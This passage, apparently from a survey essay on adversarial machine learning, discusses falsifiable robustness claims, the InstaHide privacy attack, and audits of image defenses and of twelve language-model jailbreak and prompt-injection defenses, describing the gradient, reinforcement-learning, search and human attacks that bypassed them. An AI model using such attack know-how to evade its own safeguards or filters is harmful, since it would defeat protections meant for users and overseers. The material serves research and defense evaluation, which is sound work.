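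Jailbreaks are harder to judge. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on attacks has become less rigorous partly because the problems are less clearly defined for language models than for image classifiers. It can be unclear whether a jailbreak has succeeded when the answer is forbidden but useless, or dangerous but incomplete. In Anthropic's first bounty, some participants tried to meet the grading criteria by getting the model to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the details graders were looking for.

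The choice of criteria can also make a defense look better than it is. A person who wants one dangerous answer does not need a method that works on all ten questions, so a system can survive a contest for universal jailbreaks and still give some dangerous answers. Developers have an interest in the result, and in most bounties they also write the rules and judge the entries. They could settle the criteria before the contest and let an outside judge, who can see both failed and successful entries, apply them.

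## How should a robustness claim be worded so that it can be proved wrong?

A paper on a defense, like a contest, needs a rule for deciding whether an attack has succeeded, but authors often leave readers to guess the rule from the wording of the claim. Researchers learn to word their claims cautiously, and in 2018 Athalye and colleagues also asked them to make claims specific enough to test. A claim can be both cautious and testable, but some common cautious wordings make it impossible to test.

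### Caution and vagueness

Suppose a team writes that its method "may improve robustness", and another team then finds an attack that cuts the model's accuracy to 0%. The sentence is still true, because "may" allows for no improvement at all. No result could contradict it, so readers learn almost nothing from it, though many will take it to mean that the method works.

If the team isn't sure that its model keeps 60% accuracy under attack, it can claim 40%, or limit the claim to one image dataset or to smaller changes to the images. Each option lowers the risk of being wrong and still leaves a claim that somebody could refute.

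Two of the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 came with testable claims, one modest and one ambitious. Cascade adversarial training trains a model partly on adversarial examples made for an earlier model. Its designers ran a strong attack themselves and claimed only 16% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.015. Athalye and colleagues could not refute this claim, though it described a weak defense. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers claimed 80% accuracy at about twice that limit, and Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%. Both claims stated an accuracy and a limit on the attacker, so critics knew exactly what to test.

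Another cautious phrase is "under the attacks we tried". Any one attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the phrase turns a claim about a defense into a report of an experiment. "Our model kept 60% accuracy under the attacks we tried" remains true after someone finds an attack that leaves 5%. Authors should report such results, but readers also want to know whether they expect the defense to withstand other attacks. Athalye and colleagues hold that a strong defense must withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. Authors who expect this of their defense have to say so separately.

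### What should a testable claim contain?

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a testable claim that states an accuracy (90%), a limit on changes to each pixel value (0.031, or about 8 of 256 steps) and the attacker's access (full white-box). Without the accuracy figure, no result would contradict the claim. Anyone could refute it by painting over the picture if it set no limit on changes. If it didn't specify the attacker's access, the people making the claim could dismiss a successful attack by saying that the attacker knew too much.

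Questions about the attacker's access sometimes come up after an attack. One ICLR 2018 defense rebuilds each image from small patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues defeated it, but noted after corresponding with its designers that it might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know exactly how it rebuilt the images. That would be a different claim and would need a separate test.

Researchers also use terms such as "grey-box" in different ways. Athalye and colleagues recommend listing what the attacker knows instead:

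- the model's design and its internal values
- the training method and the training data
- any random choices the defense makes, or only how it makes them
- whether the attacker can query the model, and whether it returns full scores or just a label.

They would let authors keep some of this secret, but think any convincing threat model assumes the attacker at least knows the model's design and training method and can query the model.

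Athalye and colleagues' example claim is still incomplete on its own, since it doesn't specify the pictures or the exact model. They say elsewhere that authors must specify a defense completely, including all its settings, before anyone can test a claim about it. They suggest releasing the code and a trained model. When they wrote, complete code had been released for only four of the nine defenses they studied.

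In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues argue that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. They write that defenses without a threat model are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If a team says only that its classifier is "robust", a critic can refute the claim by turning a picture of a cat into one of a dog. But the team can also dismiss any successful attack as one it never meant to cover. They want a threat model even from researchers who have no real attacker in mind and only want to measure a model's worst-case behavior.

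The claim also needs a measure. Two common kinds described in the checklist are the model's worst performance within a fixed limit on changes to the input, and the average or median size of the smallest change that fools the model. These can rank defenses differently. One model might withstand tiny changes to every picture but fail at slightly larger ones, while another fails at tiny changes to half the pictures but withstands large changes to the rest.

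Attackers have a matching duty to stay within the threat model. In the checklist's example, a defense claims to withstand changes with a total size of up to 1.5, where the total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who instead changes each pixel value by up to 0.1 has not broken it. On a color picture of 32 by 32 pixels, changing all 3,072 values by 0.1 would give:

*√3,072 × 0.1 ≈ 5.5*

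That is more than three times the limit. The attack may still show that the defense has little practical value, but the critic must say that the attack falls outside the original claim. Readers should check whether an attack stays within the limit, because the first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* accidentally allowed changes of up to 160 steps instead of 8.

Claims about language models can follow the same pattern, although limits on text are harder to define. In a hypothetical case, a team might claim that an attacker will get an assistant to forward a private file in at most 5% of attempts on 100 named tasks. The claim would cover any attacker who controls one email of up to 200 words, knows the whole system and can query it up to 10,000 times. A critic would know what to try, and anyone could check whether the assistant forwarded the file.

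### The InstaHide dispute

InstaHide is meant to protect the pictures used to train a model, not to defend against adversarial examples. The dispute about it concerned the same problem, because its designers and critics disagreed about what the designers had claimed.

Huang, Song and colleagues designed *InstaHide* (2020) so that hospitals, for example, could train a shared model without revealing their patients' data. The strongest version blends two private pictures with four public ones, giving each a random weight. It then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel values, so 0.4 may become −0.4. It makes new random choices each time the model goes through the training data. Models trained on these encoded pictures reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for ordinary training.

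Huang and colleagues wrote that an encoded picture "effectively hides" everything about the original except its label. They estimated how many combinations of public pictures an attacker would have to try in the most obvious attack on a single encoded picture. If *k* is the number of pictures blended together:

*combinations ≈ 10 to the power of 7(k − 2)*

For the version with six pictures, that is 10 to the power of 28. They also gave reasons why attacks might not do much better. However, their mathematical argument was about the hardest possible patterns of pixel values, and they acknowledged that an attacker might exploit regularities in real pictures.

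In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, Carlini (2020) argued that the InstaHide paper made no refutable claim because it never defined privacy. A privacy definition typically states what an attacker must be unable to learn and under what conditions. Differential privacy, for instance, limits how well anyone can tell whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Without a definition, critics can only show that a method fails the definitions they think of, and its designers can always say they meant another one.

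When Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, attacked InstaHide, they therefore had to supply their own definitions. Under the stricter one, an attacker who sees the encoded data should be unable to tell which of two datasets it came from. They proved that no encoding that is useful for training can fully achieve this. For a dataset of *n* examples and some constant *c*, an attacker can choose two datasets that differ in a single example and then guess which one was encoded, with:

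*probability of a correct guess ≥ ½ + c/n*

This advantage may be tiny for a large dataset, so the proof alone doesn't show that InstaHide is useless. Their looser definition requires only that an attacker can't reconstruct the pictures. They call this arguably the weakest privacy anyone could expect.

In *InstaHide Challenge* (2020), Huang and colleagues released 5,000 encoded pictures made from 100 private ones and asked researchers to recover the originals. Their paper counts an attack as successful if it "substantially recovers a significant fraction of original images". The challenge page has more precise measures, including a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical pictures, but it uses them to rank attacks and sets no minimum score for success. A partial recovery could therefore have led to another argument about whether the attack had succeeded.

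Carlini also complained that the challenge came out four months after Huang and colleagues began presenting the paper. Until then, he wrote, nobody could say with certainty that InstaHide was insecure.

**The attack.** Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private pictures. Their main attack works in four steps:

1. Ignore the sign of every pixel value. Flipping signs at random hides only whether a value was positive or negative, so 0.4 and −0.4 both become 0.4.
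2. Train a neural network on other pictures to tell whether two encoded pictures share a private original. It was right 91% of the time.
3. Use its answers to sort the encoded pictures into 100 groups, one for each original. A second network, which compares an encoded picture with four members of a group at once, raised the accuracy to 96%. Each encoded picture goes into two groups because it contains two private pictures.
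4. Read the blending weights from the encoded labels, then calculate which 100 originals best fit all the encoded pictures. Each original appears in about 100 of them, so the other pictures blended with it largely average out.

The best version of this attack on the challenge's leaderboard has an average similarity score of 0.90. A separate attack scored 0.98 by exploiting the ordinary random-number generator that Huang and colleagues used to make the challenge. A secure generator would have prevented this second attack, so it is fair that the leaderboard describes the problem as a bug in the challenge data and not a fundamental fault of InstaHide. The main attack doesn't depend on the bug.

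Sanjeev Arora, the senior member of the InstaHide team, replied in a blog post that his team had never meant it to be "mission-critical encryption" comparable to RSA, a widely used encryption method. He also said that the attack was not yet cost-effective in the settings his team had in mind. Carlini accused the team of changing the standard after the attack, because the paper had not said this beforehand. He estimated that renting the computing power for the main attack would cost less than $20.

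Huang and colleagues also discuss the attack in a revised version of the paper. They object that it cannot recover a picture from a single encoding, and that its running time grows with the cube of the dataset's size, which makes large datasets harder to attack. They add that their challenge tested an unusually demanding use, because an attacker would normally see only the changes to the model that each participant calculates from the encoded pictures.

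Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack that weakens the objection about single encodings. It usually recovers a picture almost perfectly from one encoding, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. The attack requires the public pictures used for blending, which Huang and colleagues did not release with the challenge. But they had presented the use of public pictures as a strength, and their estimate of 10 to the power of 28 is for an attacker who has those pictures and must find the right combination. The second attack shows that this estimate was far too high.

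Carlini was therefore right that the paper lacked a definition of privacy, but he went too far in saying that it contained nothing refutable. Its cost estimate was specific enough for his own team to contradict. Cheap, moderate protection can also be worth having if its designers say how strong it is, although Carlini wrote that nobody should design a method to offer only "some" security. Huang and colleagues could have claimed, for example, that nobody could recover pictures with an average similarity above 0.5 from 50 encodings of each original for less than $10,000. Carlini's team would have refuted this for $20, and the two sides would have had less to argue about. Huang and colleagues could have made a separate claim about attackers who never see the encoded pictures, which the attack would not have refuted.

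The first version of *An Attack on InstaHide* appeared on 10 November 2020. About three weeks later, Nokia gave InstaHide second place in its Bell Labs Prize. Second place was worth $50,000 and the competition drew 208 proposals, according to Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team for method to meld privacy*. Carlini at first criticized the team for not withdrawing its entry, but added a correction after the team told him that it had sent the attack to the judges, who made the award with full knowledge of it. Carlini recalls that the presenter admitted not understanding how InstaHide was secure but said that "it works nonetheless".

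Two years later, Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* that a simple addition to InstaHide, altering the training pictures in standard ways, defeats the original attack. They then broke the altered version with a new attack. A claim about "InstaHide" could refer to either version, so authors also need to name the exact version they mean.

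### From a slogan to a dated prediction

The following illustration rewrites one invented claim in four steps.

*Sweeping:* "Our defense makes image classifiers robust to adversarial examples."

*Hedged:* "Our defense may make image classifiers more robust to adversarial examples."

A testable claim would be "Our released model correctly labels at least 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images under every change of up to 8 steps per pixel value, even if the attacker knows the model and the defense completely."

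The claim can include a dated prediction, such as "We think there is an 80% chance that nobody will have refuted this claim for version 1.0 of our code and model by 31 December 2028, provided that at least three outside teams have each spent 40 hours attacking that version."

The first claim is so broad that any mistake by the classifier might refute it. The second is too weak to be proved wrong. The third can be proved wrong but never finally confirmed, because somebody may always find a better attack. The fourth has an end date, after which anyone can see whether it was correct.

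A dated prediction fails only if someone finds and demonstrates a successful attack, whereas the testable claim is false if such an attack exists, even if nobody ever finds it. A prediction about an obscure defense could therefore come true simply because nobody had tried to break it. The condition about outside teams is meant to prevent this. In the example, a successful attack would prove the prediction wrong, however quickly someone found it. If nobody succeeded and fewer than three teams had made a serious attempt, the prediction would be void.

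Only some of these elements come from the proposals by Athalye, Carlini and their colleagues:

| Element | In the example | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen code | Version 1.0 of the code and model | Athalye and colleagues ask for a complete specification, preferably with code and a trained model |
| Threat model | 8 steps per pixel value, full knowledge | Both the 2018 paper and the 2019 checklist |
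| Measure | Share of CIFAR-10 test pictures labeled correctly | Both |
| Threshold | 60% | The 2018 paper, in its model claim |
| Attacker effort | Three teams, 40 hours each | Neither |
| Deadline | 31 December 2028 | Neither |
| Probability | 80% | Neither |

The 40 hours in the example are a minimum, to ensure that someone has tried hard enough for the defense's survival to count as evidence of robustness. An attacker may spend as long as necessary, so the requirement is consistent with Athalye and colleagues' rejection of artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. If an attack on one defense takes a second and an equally successful attack on another takes ten, they say, the second defense is no more robust. The designers of a defense that randomly resizes pictures had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally *impossible*", but Athalye and colleagues found a practical way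 to do it and cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

Defense papers do not normally include dated predictions, and it is an open question whether any has. The InstaHide challenge had some elements of a dated prediction, including fixed data and a way to measure success, but it had no deadline and its designers gave no probability.

### How would anyone score the prediction?

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. If *p* is the stated probability that the defense will stand, and *o* is 1 if it stands and 0 if it falls:

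*score = (p − o)²*

Lower scores are better. The 80% forecast in the illustration scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the defense holds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails.

| Stated chance that the defense will stand | Score if it stands | Score if it falls |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

This rule rewards authors for stating what they really believe. If they privately think that the defense has an even chance but announce 80%, they can expect an average score of 0.34:

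*0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34*

If they had announced 50%, they would have scored 0.25. Exaggeration therefore makes their expected score worse, and so does false modesty.

A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because a defense with an 80% chance of surviving will still be broken one time in five. Judging a research group's forecasts would require a record of many predictions. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defenses they examined. If the designers of those defenses had each forecast an 80% chance of survival, their average Brier score would have been 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 they would have received for forecasting 50% each time. The thirteen were not a random sample, but a record like that would make readers doubt the next 80% forecast.

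Authors could still get good scores by making safe predictions, such as a 99% chance that accuracy will stay above 1%. The score measures whether their confidence was justified, not whether the defense is useful, so readers have to look at the threshold too. Someone would also have to keep the records, confirm successful attacks and decide whether the outside teams had made a serious attempt. A bad score would probably matter little to authors whose paper was already published, unless reviewers or readers looked it up.

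### Preregistration

A dated prediction concerns what other people will find after publication. In preregistration, researchers write down their plan before running their own experiments, so that they cannot change the question after seeing the results. Some journals in other sciences go further and accept papers based on the plan.

A workshop at NeurIPS 2020 reviewed machine learning proposals before the experiments were run. Each proposal described an idea and the experiments that would test it, but contained no results. If defenses were reviewed this way, authors would lose nothing by attacking their own work as hard as they could, because reviewers would already have judged the plan. That would address Carlini's complaint that a researcher who breaks a defense before publication has nothing to publish.

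Defense papers are hard to plan fully in advance, however, because an adaptive attack depends on what evaluators learn during testing. Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to ask why existing attacks fail against a defense and then change the attacks accordingly, and much of this can be learned only by trying. A team that ran only the attacks in its original plan might therefore test its defense badly. It could sensibly fix the threat model, the measure, the threshold and a minimum number of hours in advance, and leave the choice of attacks open. It could also promise to report every attack it tries, including those added later.

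### Would authors write claims like these?

Authors have little reason to word their claims so that they can be proved wrong if reviewers prefer sweeping claims to narrow ones, as Carlini complained in 2020. A team that put a 60% threshold and an 80% forecast in its abstract would be at a disadvantage against one that just called its model robust. Carlini gave no figures for how often this happens, but the incentive is plausible, so voluntary forecasts might stay rare. A conference could remove the disadvantage by requiring the same statement from every defense paper.

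Qualifications also tend to disappear when other people cite a paper. Carlini and David Wagner tested defenses against attackers who didn't know a defense was in place, solely to show that some defenses failed even then. Other researchers later cited their paper to justify assuming such attackers. In the 2019 checklist, Carlini and Wagner say they regret not making their purpose explicit and ask people to stop citing the paper this way.

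Readers may miss even a public disavowal. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers. Its paper has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. Authors can't control how others describe their work, but stating the limits in the same sentence as the result makes them harder to drop. Others are more likely to repeat the limit if authors write "60% accuracy under changes of up to 8 steps" than if they write "60% robust accuracy" and explain the limit four pages later.

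Authors may also make a testable but nearly worthless claim by choosing an easy threat model, such as an attacker who knows nothing about the defense and can change each pixel value by only one step. Athalye and colleagues reject unrealistic restrictions on attackers, and according to the checklist, there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Precise wording at least lets readers see how easy the conditions are. Reviewers could ask for a second claim under a standard threat model, so that defenses tested under unusual ones could still be compared with others.

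A narrow threat model can be legitimate. Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on pixel changes don't match what real attackers do, but they think a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Robustness to small pixel changes can therefore be a useful minimum test, as long as nobody presents it as protection against every attack.

### What do NeurIPS and TMLR require?

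In its 2025 paper checklist, NeurIPS asks authors whether the main claims in their abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. It advises that claims should match the results and indicate how far those results are likely to apply in other settings. It also tells reviewers not to penalize authors for being honest about limitations, which should help authors who state a narrow threat model.

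The journal TMLR asks its reviewers whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports a paper's claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. Authors who have claimed too much can add evidence or narrow the claim. This reduces the pressure Carlini described, because a modest result doesn't have to look like a breakthrough.

Both rules discourage exaggeration, but neither requires a robustness claim that an experiment could refute. A claim that a defense "may improve robustness" could satisfy both with very little evidence. The ACM CCS rule that machine-learning security papers must state a threat model comes closer, though it doesn't require a threshold. A conference that wanted testable claims could add one question to its form for defense papers, asking authors what result would prove their main claim wrong.

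## Did evaluations improve after the advice was published?

Researchers have had published advice on testing defenses and wording their claims since 2018, longer than conferences have tried any of the other reforms. Several teams have since audited published defenses by attacking them again. The audits show that far more researchers began attacking their own image defenses, as the advice recommended, but stronger attacks still defeated most of the defenses. The audits can't show whether the advice helped, because nobody designed them to measure that.

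| Year | Publication | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Audit of nine image defenses, with advice on claims and testing | Six broken, one partly broken, two held |
| 2019 | Checklist for authors, readers and reviewers | |
| 2020 | Audit of thirteen image defenses | All thirteen broken |
| 2022 | Audit of nine image defenses that adjust themselves during use | All nine less robust than reported |
| 2025 | Audit of twelve language-model defenses | All twelve bypassed, most of them in over 90% of attempts |

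### Image defenses before and after the checklist

The 2018 audit by Athalye and colleagues covered nearly all the defenses at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. They left out two with proofs and one that claimed only to withstand attackers who can't see inside the model. The remaining nine included a method for detecting adversarial examples that its designers had not proposed as a defense.

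Six of the nine defenses kept at most 9% accuracy under attack when tested without added adversarial training. Some of the original tests had been very weak. One defense switches off parts of the network at random, and its designers had tested it only with a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues used many steps, averaging over ten random draws at each step, and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

The partly broken defense, Defense-GAN, replaces each picture of a digit with the closest match that an image generator can produce. The generator can also produce adversarial examples, so a perfect version of this defense would have had 0% accuracy under attack. In practice, the search for the closest match is imperfect. This disrupted the attack, and the defense kept 55% accuracy.

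The two claims that held were both for defenses that train on adversarial examples. The developers of the better-known method had already run every test for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend. This suggests that careful testing leads to reliable claims, though it is only one case.

The checklist followed in February 2019. Carlini and eight colleagues, from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, wrote it, and they included people who had built defenses as well as people who had broken them. They chose each item because they knew of several faulty evaluations that it would have exposed. For example, researchers should check that doubling the number of attack steps makes no difference, and that the same attack succeeds on a similar model without the defense. Using the checklist was voluntary, and ACM CCS and IEEE S&P still don't require its central item, an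 adaptive attack.

For the 2020 audit, Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS that each illustrated a different idea. If they expected two defenses to fail the same way, they included only one. They report on every defense they selected, so they did not leave out any that resisted their attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. According to Carlini, ten of the thirteen defense papers they studied had included such an attack. The designers of all thirteen defenses had published their code or supplied it on request, while complete code was available for only four of the nine defenses studied in 2018. But Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defenses, reducing most to the accuracy of an undefended model. They contacted the designers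 of every defense, and all but one team, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Defenses were still failing for much the same reason as in 2018, obfuscated gradients, although Carlini had expected to find that they had "undeniably" improved. Some designers had argued at length that their defense did not have this problem. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defenses, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. In several of those papers, the attack tried to maximize a score that could be very high while the model still gave the right label, so it could have failed even if it had found the highest possible score.

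Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) studied nine defenses that do extra work on each picture as they classify it, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Some clean the picture in many small steps, while others adjust the model itself. Seven of the nine had appeared at a conference or workshop. The table shows five of the defenses, tested on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the underlying model without the defense.

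| Defense | Reported | Measured in the audit | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Adaptive Denoising Purification | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| SODEF | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the nine defenses made the underlying model weaker. All nine slowed it down, one by a factor of more than 500.

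SODEF's figure was inflated partly because AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails to fool a model. SODEF's designers had run AutoAttack on the underlying model and then tested SODEF on the pictures it returned. Because the underlying model was already fairly robust, most of those pictures were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead used pictures altered to push the underlying model as far as possible towards a wrong answer, and SODEF then did slightly worse than that model on its own.

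In the published results for the self-supervised method, a single-step attack often did more damage than one with many steps, which the 2019 checklist lists as evidence of a faulty test. The method still appeared at ICLR, though in this case a reviewer with the checklist could have spotted the problem without running any attacks. The faults found in these audits were not unusual, since eleven of the thirteen original evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues examined failed their binarization test.

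### Twelve language-model defenses

By 2025, much of the field had moved from image classifiers to language models. Nasr and colleagues selected twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection to cover a wide range of techniques. For most of these defenses, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Type of defense | Defenses | Attack success in the audit |
|---|---|---|
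| Extra wording in the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | At least 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | At least 90%, except PIGuard (71%) |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

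The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters are for assistants that use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests differed between defenses, so the table is not a ranking. Attacks sometimes succeeded far more often in the audit than in the original tests. MetaSecAlign's designers reported that 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, compared with a 96% success rate in the audit.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack:

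- *Gradient-based attacks* use the model's internal values to choose changes to the text.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work.
- *Search* repeatedly rewords the attacks that have done best so far.
- *Human attackers* try ideas by hand and learn from the responses.

For each defense, they ran whichever of the four attacks they thought most likely to succeed. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the automatic attackers sometimes earned a high score without achieving their goal.

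The results depended on the model as well as the defense. With Spotlighting, which marks trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it, search attacks succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Without any defense, GPT-5 Mini stopped every fixed attack, but search attacks succeeded 75% of the time. Researchers who tested a useless defense on this model with those fixed attacks would therefore have measured a 0% attack success rate.

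PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but an assistant using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defense.

More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. The 40 challenges covered five defenses and ten models, and each defense also had a matching challenge without protection. Entrants wrote text to be planted in material that an AI assistant would read, then watched how the assistant reacted. They were not told whether a defense was in place. Shorter successful texts earned more points, which encouraged entrants to keep improving an attack after it had worked.

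Nasr and colleagues report that entrants beat every challenge, but their detailed results show a success rate of 0.0% for three of the protected challenges. Both may be true, because a single success among several thousand attempts would round to 0.0%.

The search attack and the human entrants both tried 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people could try each combination and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search.

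According to Nasr and colleagues, testing of language-model defenses was worse than testing of image defenses had been a decade earlier. Most researchers used fixed lists of known attacks or ran general attack programs without adapting them. Adaptive attacks had become normal in tests of image defenses by 2020, but the practice evidently did not carry over to language models.

### Which defenses have survived an audit?

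Among image defenses, training on adversarial examples has the best record. The main claim made for it held up in 2018, and it also accounts for the better results in a 2022 audit of nine defenses. Four of the nine kept more than 50% robust accuracy, but each was built on a model that was already robust and did at least as well without the added defense.

None of the language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested survived their attacks, but they left out one promising group. CaMeL and similar systems have the assistant plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so planted text can't change the plan, and attacks on most of the chosen test tasks were certain to fail. Nasr and colleagues note that these systems suit only a limited range of tasks, and suggest testing them on tasks where the assistant has to decide what to do based on what it reads.

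The audits of 2026 have found a few defenses that withstood attack, all of which rely on something other than the model's own judgment. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, only a check in ordinary program code kept a set of secrets from leaking. The same attacker extracted every secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they had only their default safety settings, and did so within ten rounds for the first two. However, the successful check only had to find known secrets in an answer, which is easier than recognizing every harmful action.

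Progent, which restricts the actions an assistant may take, has withstood two outside tests. AutoDojo's adapted attacks did not get past it, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports an attack success rate of 4.2% that fell to 2.6% under an adaptive attack. Progent's designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and the outside tests confirmed their result.

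The evidence is still weak. The second test is preliminary, has not been peer-reviewed and reports a sample size of three. The adaptive attack also did worse than the fixed one when it should have done better, which the 2019 checklist treats as a reason to suspect the attack. The difference may be chance, or the adaptive attack may have been poor. In another benchmark with more realistic tasks, Progent had trouble setting the right permissions and was too restrictive.

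Researchers have continued to break other defenses. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) breaks a published defense that checks the values a language model computes internally for signs of a jailbreak, and proposes a replacement. It also describes an attack by two other researchers on Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defenses in the 2025 audit. They made only three changes to the attack that the designers of Circuit Breakers had used in their own tests, and the modified attack succeeded every time.

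### More adaptive attacks, but often weak ones

The clearest improvement is that more authors tried to break their own defenses before publishing. In 2017, the designer of an image defense could publish without doing this, but by 2020 few skipped it. Authors also became more willing to share their code, which makes it much easier for others to check their claims.

The quality of the attempts has improved much less. The designers of Data Sentinel, for example, trained it against adaptive attackers and found that it detected almost all of their attacks, but a stronger attacker bypassed it in every case. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that the corrected attack on that defense needed no new techniques, as Tramèr and colleagues had said of their own attacks four years earlier. Authors seem to have the tools they need but lack practice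 in adapting them.

The closest available figure to a count of defense papers that follow the 2019 checklist comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that an attacker plants in a model during training. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined 183 papers on backdoor defenses, nearly all of them from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

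These figures seem to conflict with the same paper's introduction, where Abad and colleagues write that defenses are "almost never" tested against attackers who know about them. The count is probably more reliable because it is more specific. But researchers can consider an adaptive attacker without building a strong one, and Abad and colleagues note that considering one isn't enough to show that a defense works. Many of the papers also relied on old attacks. The newest of the five most frequently used attacks dates from 2021.

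Roughly 80% of the papers came with code. The 58% figure combines papers from eight years, so it may obscure a rise over time if backdoor researchers changed their practices as researchers on image defenses did. The figure is not enough to tell whether the checklist caused such a rise, because the checklist covers a different kind of attack.

### Why can't the audits measure the effect of the advice?

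It is tempting to compare the audits directly. In 2018, seven of nine defenses were at least partly broken, and in 2020 all thirteen were, so one might conclude that the advice made defenses worse. That would be a mistake, even if the two samples were alike. Two of the 22 defenses survived, and both were in the 2018 group. If the survivors had been distributed at random among the 22, the chance of both falling in the group of nine would be:

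*(9 ÷ 22) × (8 ÷ 21) ≈ 16%*

The apparent decline could easily be due to chance. Small samples can also miss sound defenses. If 20% of all defenses were sound, a random sample of thirteen would contain no sound ones about 5% of the time.

The samples differed, though. The 2018 audit covered nearly every white-box defense at one conference. In 2020 the attackers chose defenses that interested them and took only one of each kind, while the 2022 audit covered a single family of methods. If attackers prefer defenses that look breakable, their results will overstate how often defenses fail. Journals and conferences may add to this bias if, as Zhang argues, they reward attacks more than defenses. Researchers whose audit found nothing wrong might never publish it.

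The audits are also small. The three on images cover 31 defenses in total, equal to about 15% of the 211 papers that Carlini and colleagues gathered for AutoAdvExBench.

Timing also makes the checklist's effect hard to judge. Of the thirteen papers in the 2020 audit, one is from 2018, seven are from 2019 and five are from 2020. The 2018 paper predates the February 2019 checklist, and some of the 2019 papers were probably submitted before it appeared. But adaptive testing had already become more common by early 2018, so part of the later rise might have happened without the checklist.

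There is also no comparison group, because every author could read the advice. Nobody knows how those who followed it would have done without it. Defenses might have been even less reliable. The advice could also have helped reviewers reject the worst papers, but an audit of accepted papers would not show that benefit unless someone knew how many bad papers were accepted before.

By 2025 the models being defended had also changed, from image classifiers to language models. An attacker is allowed to change an image's pixel values only slightly but can send a language model almost any text. A higher failure rate for language-model defenses might mean that their designers tested them poorly, that language models are harder to defend, or both. Attackers had also gained years of experience and more computing power.

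### A randomized trial of expert review

A conference could run an experiment on a narrower question, whether fewer published defenses are broken when an attack expert reviews the submissions. It would randomly assign each defense submission to ordinary review or to review by an attack expert, publish the papers accepted under each, and count how many defenses from each group were broken within a year. Random assignment would make the two groups of submissions similar in other respects, including quality, topic and the authors' experience.

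The conference would have to choose the number of papers in advance. Suppose that 70% of defenses accepted after ordinary review are broken within a year, and that expert review would reduce this to 40%. The 70% is an assumption, though it is close to the 2018 result. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want at least an 80% chance (called the power of the study) of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of papers in each group is:

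*n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²*

Here *a* is 0.70, *b* is 0.40 and *m* is their average, 0.55. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The calculation has three steps:

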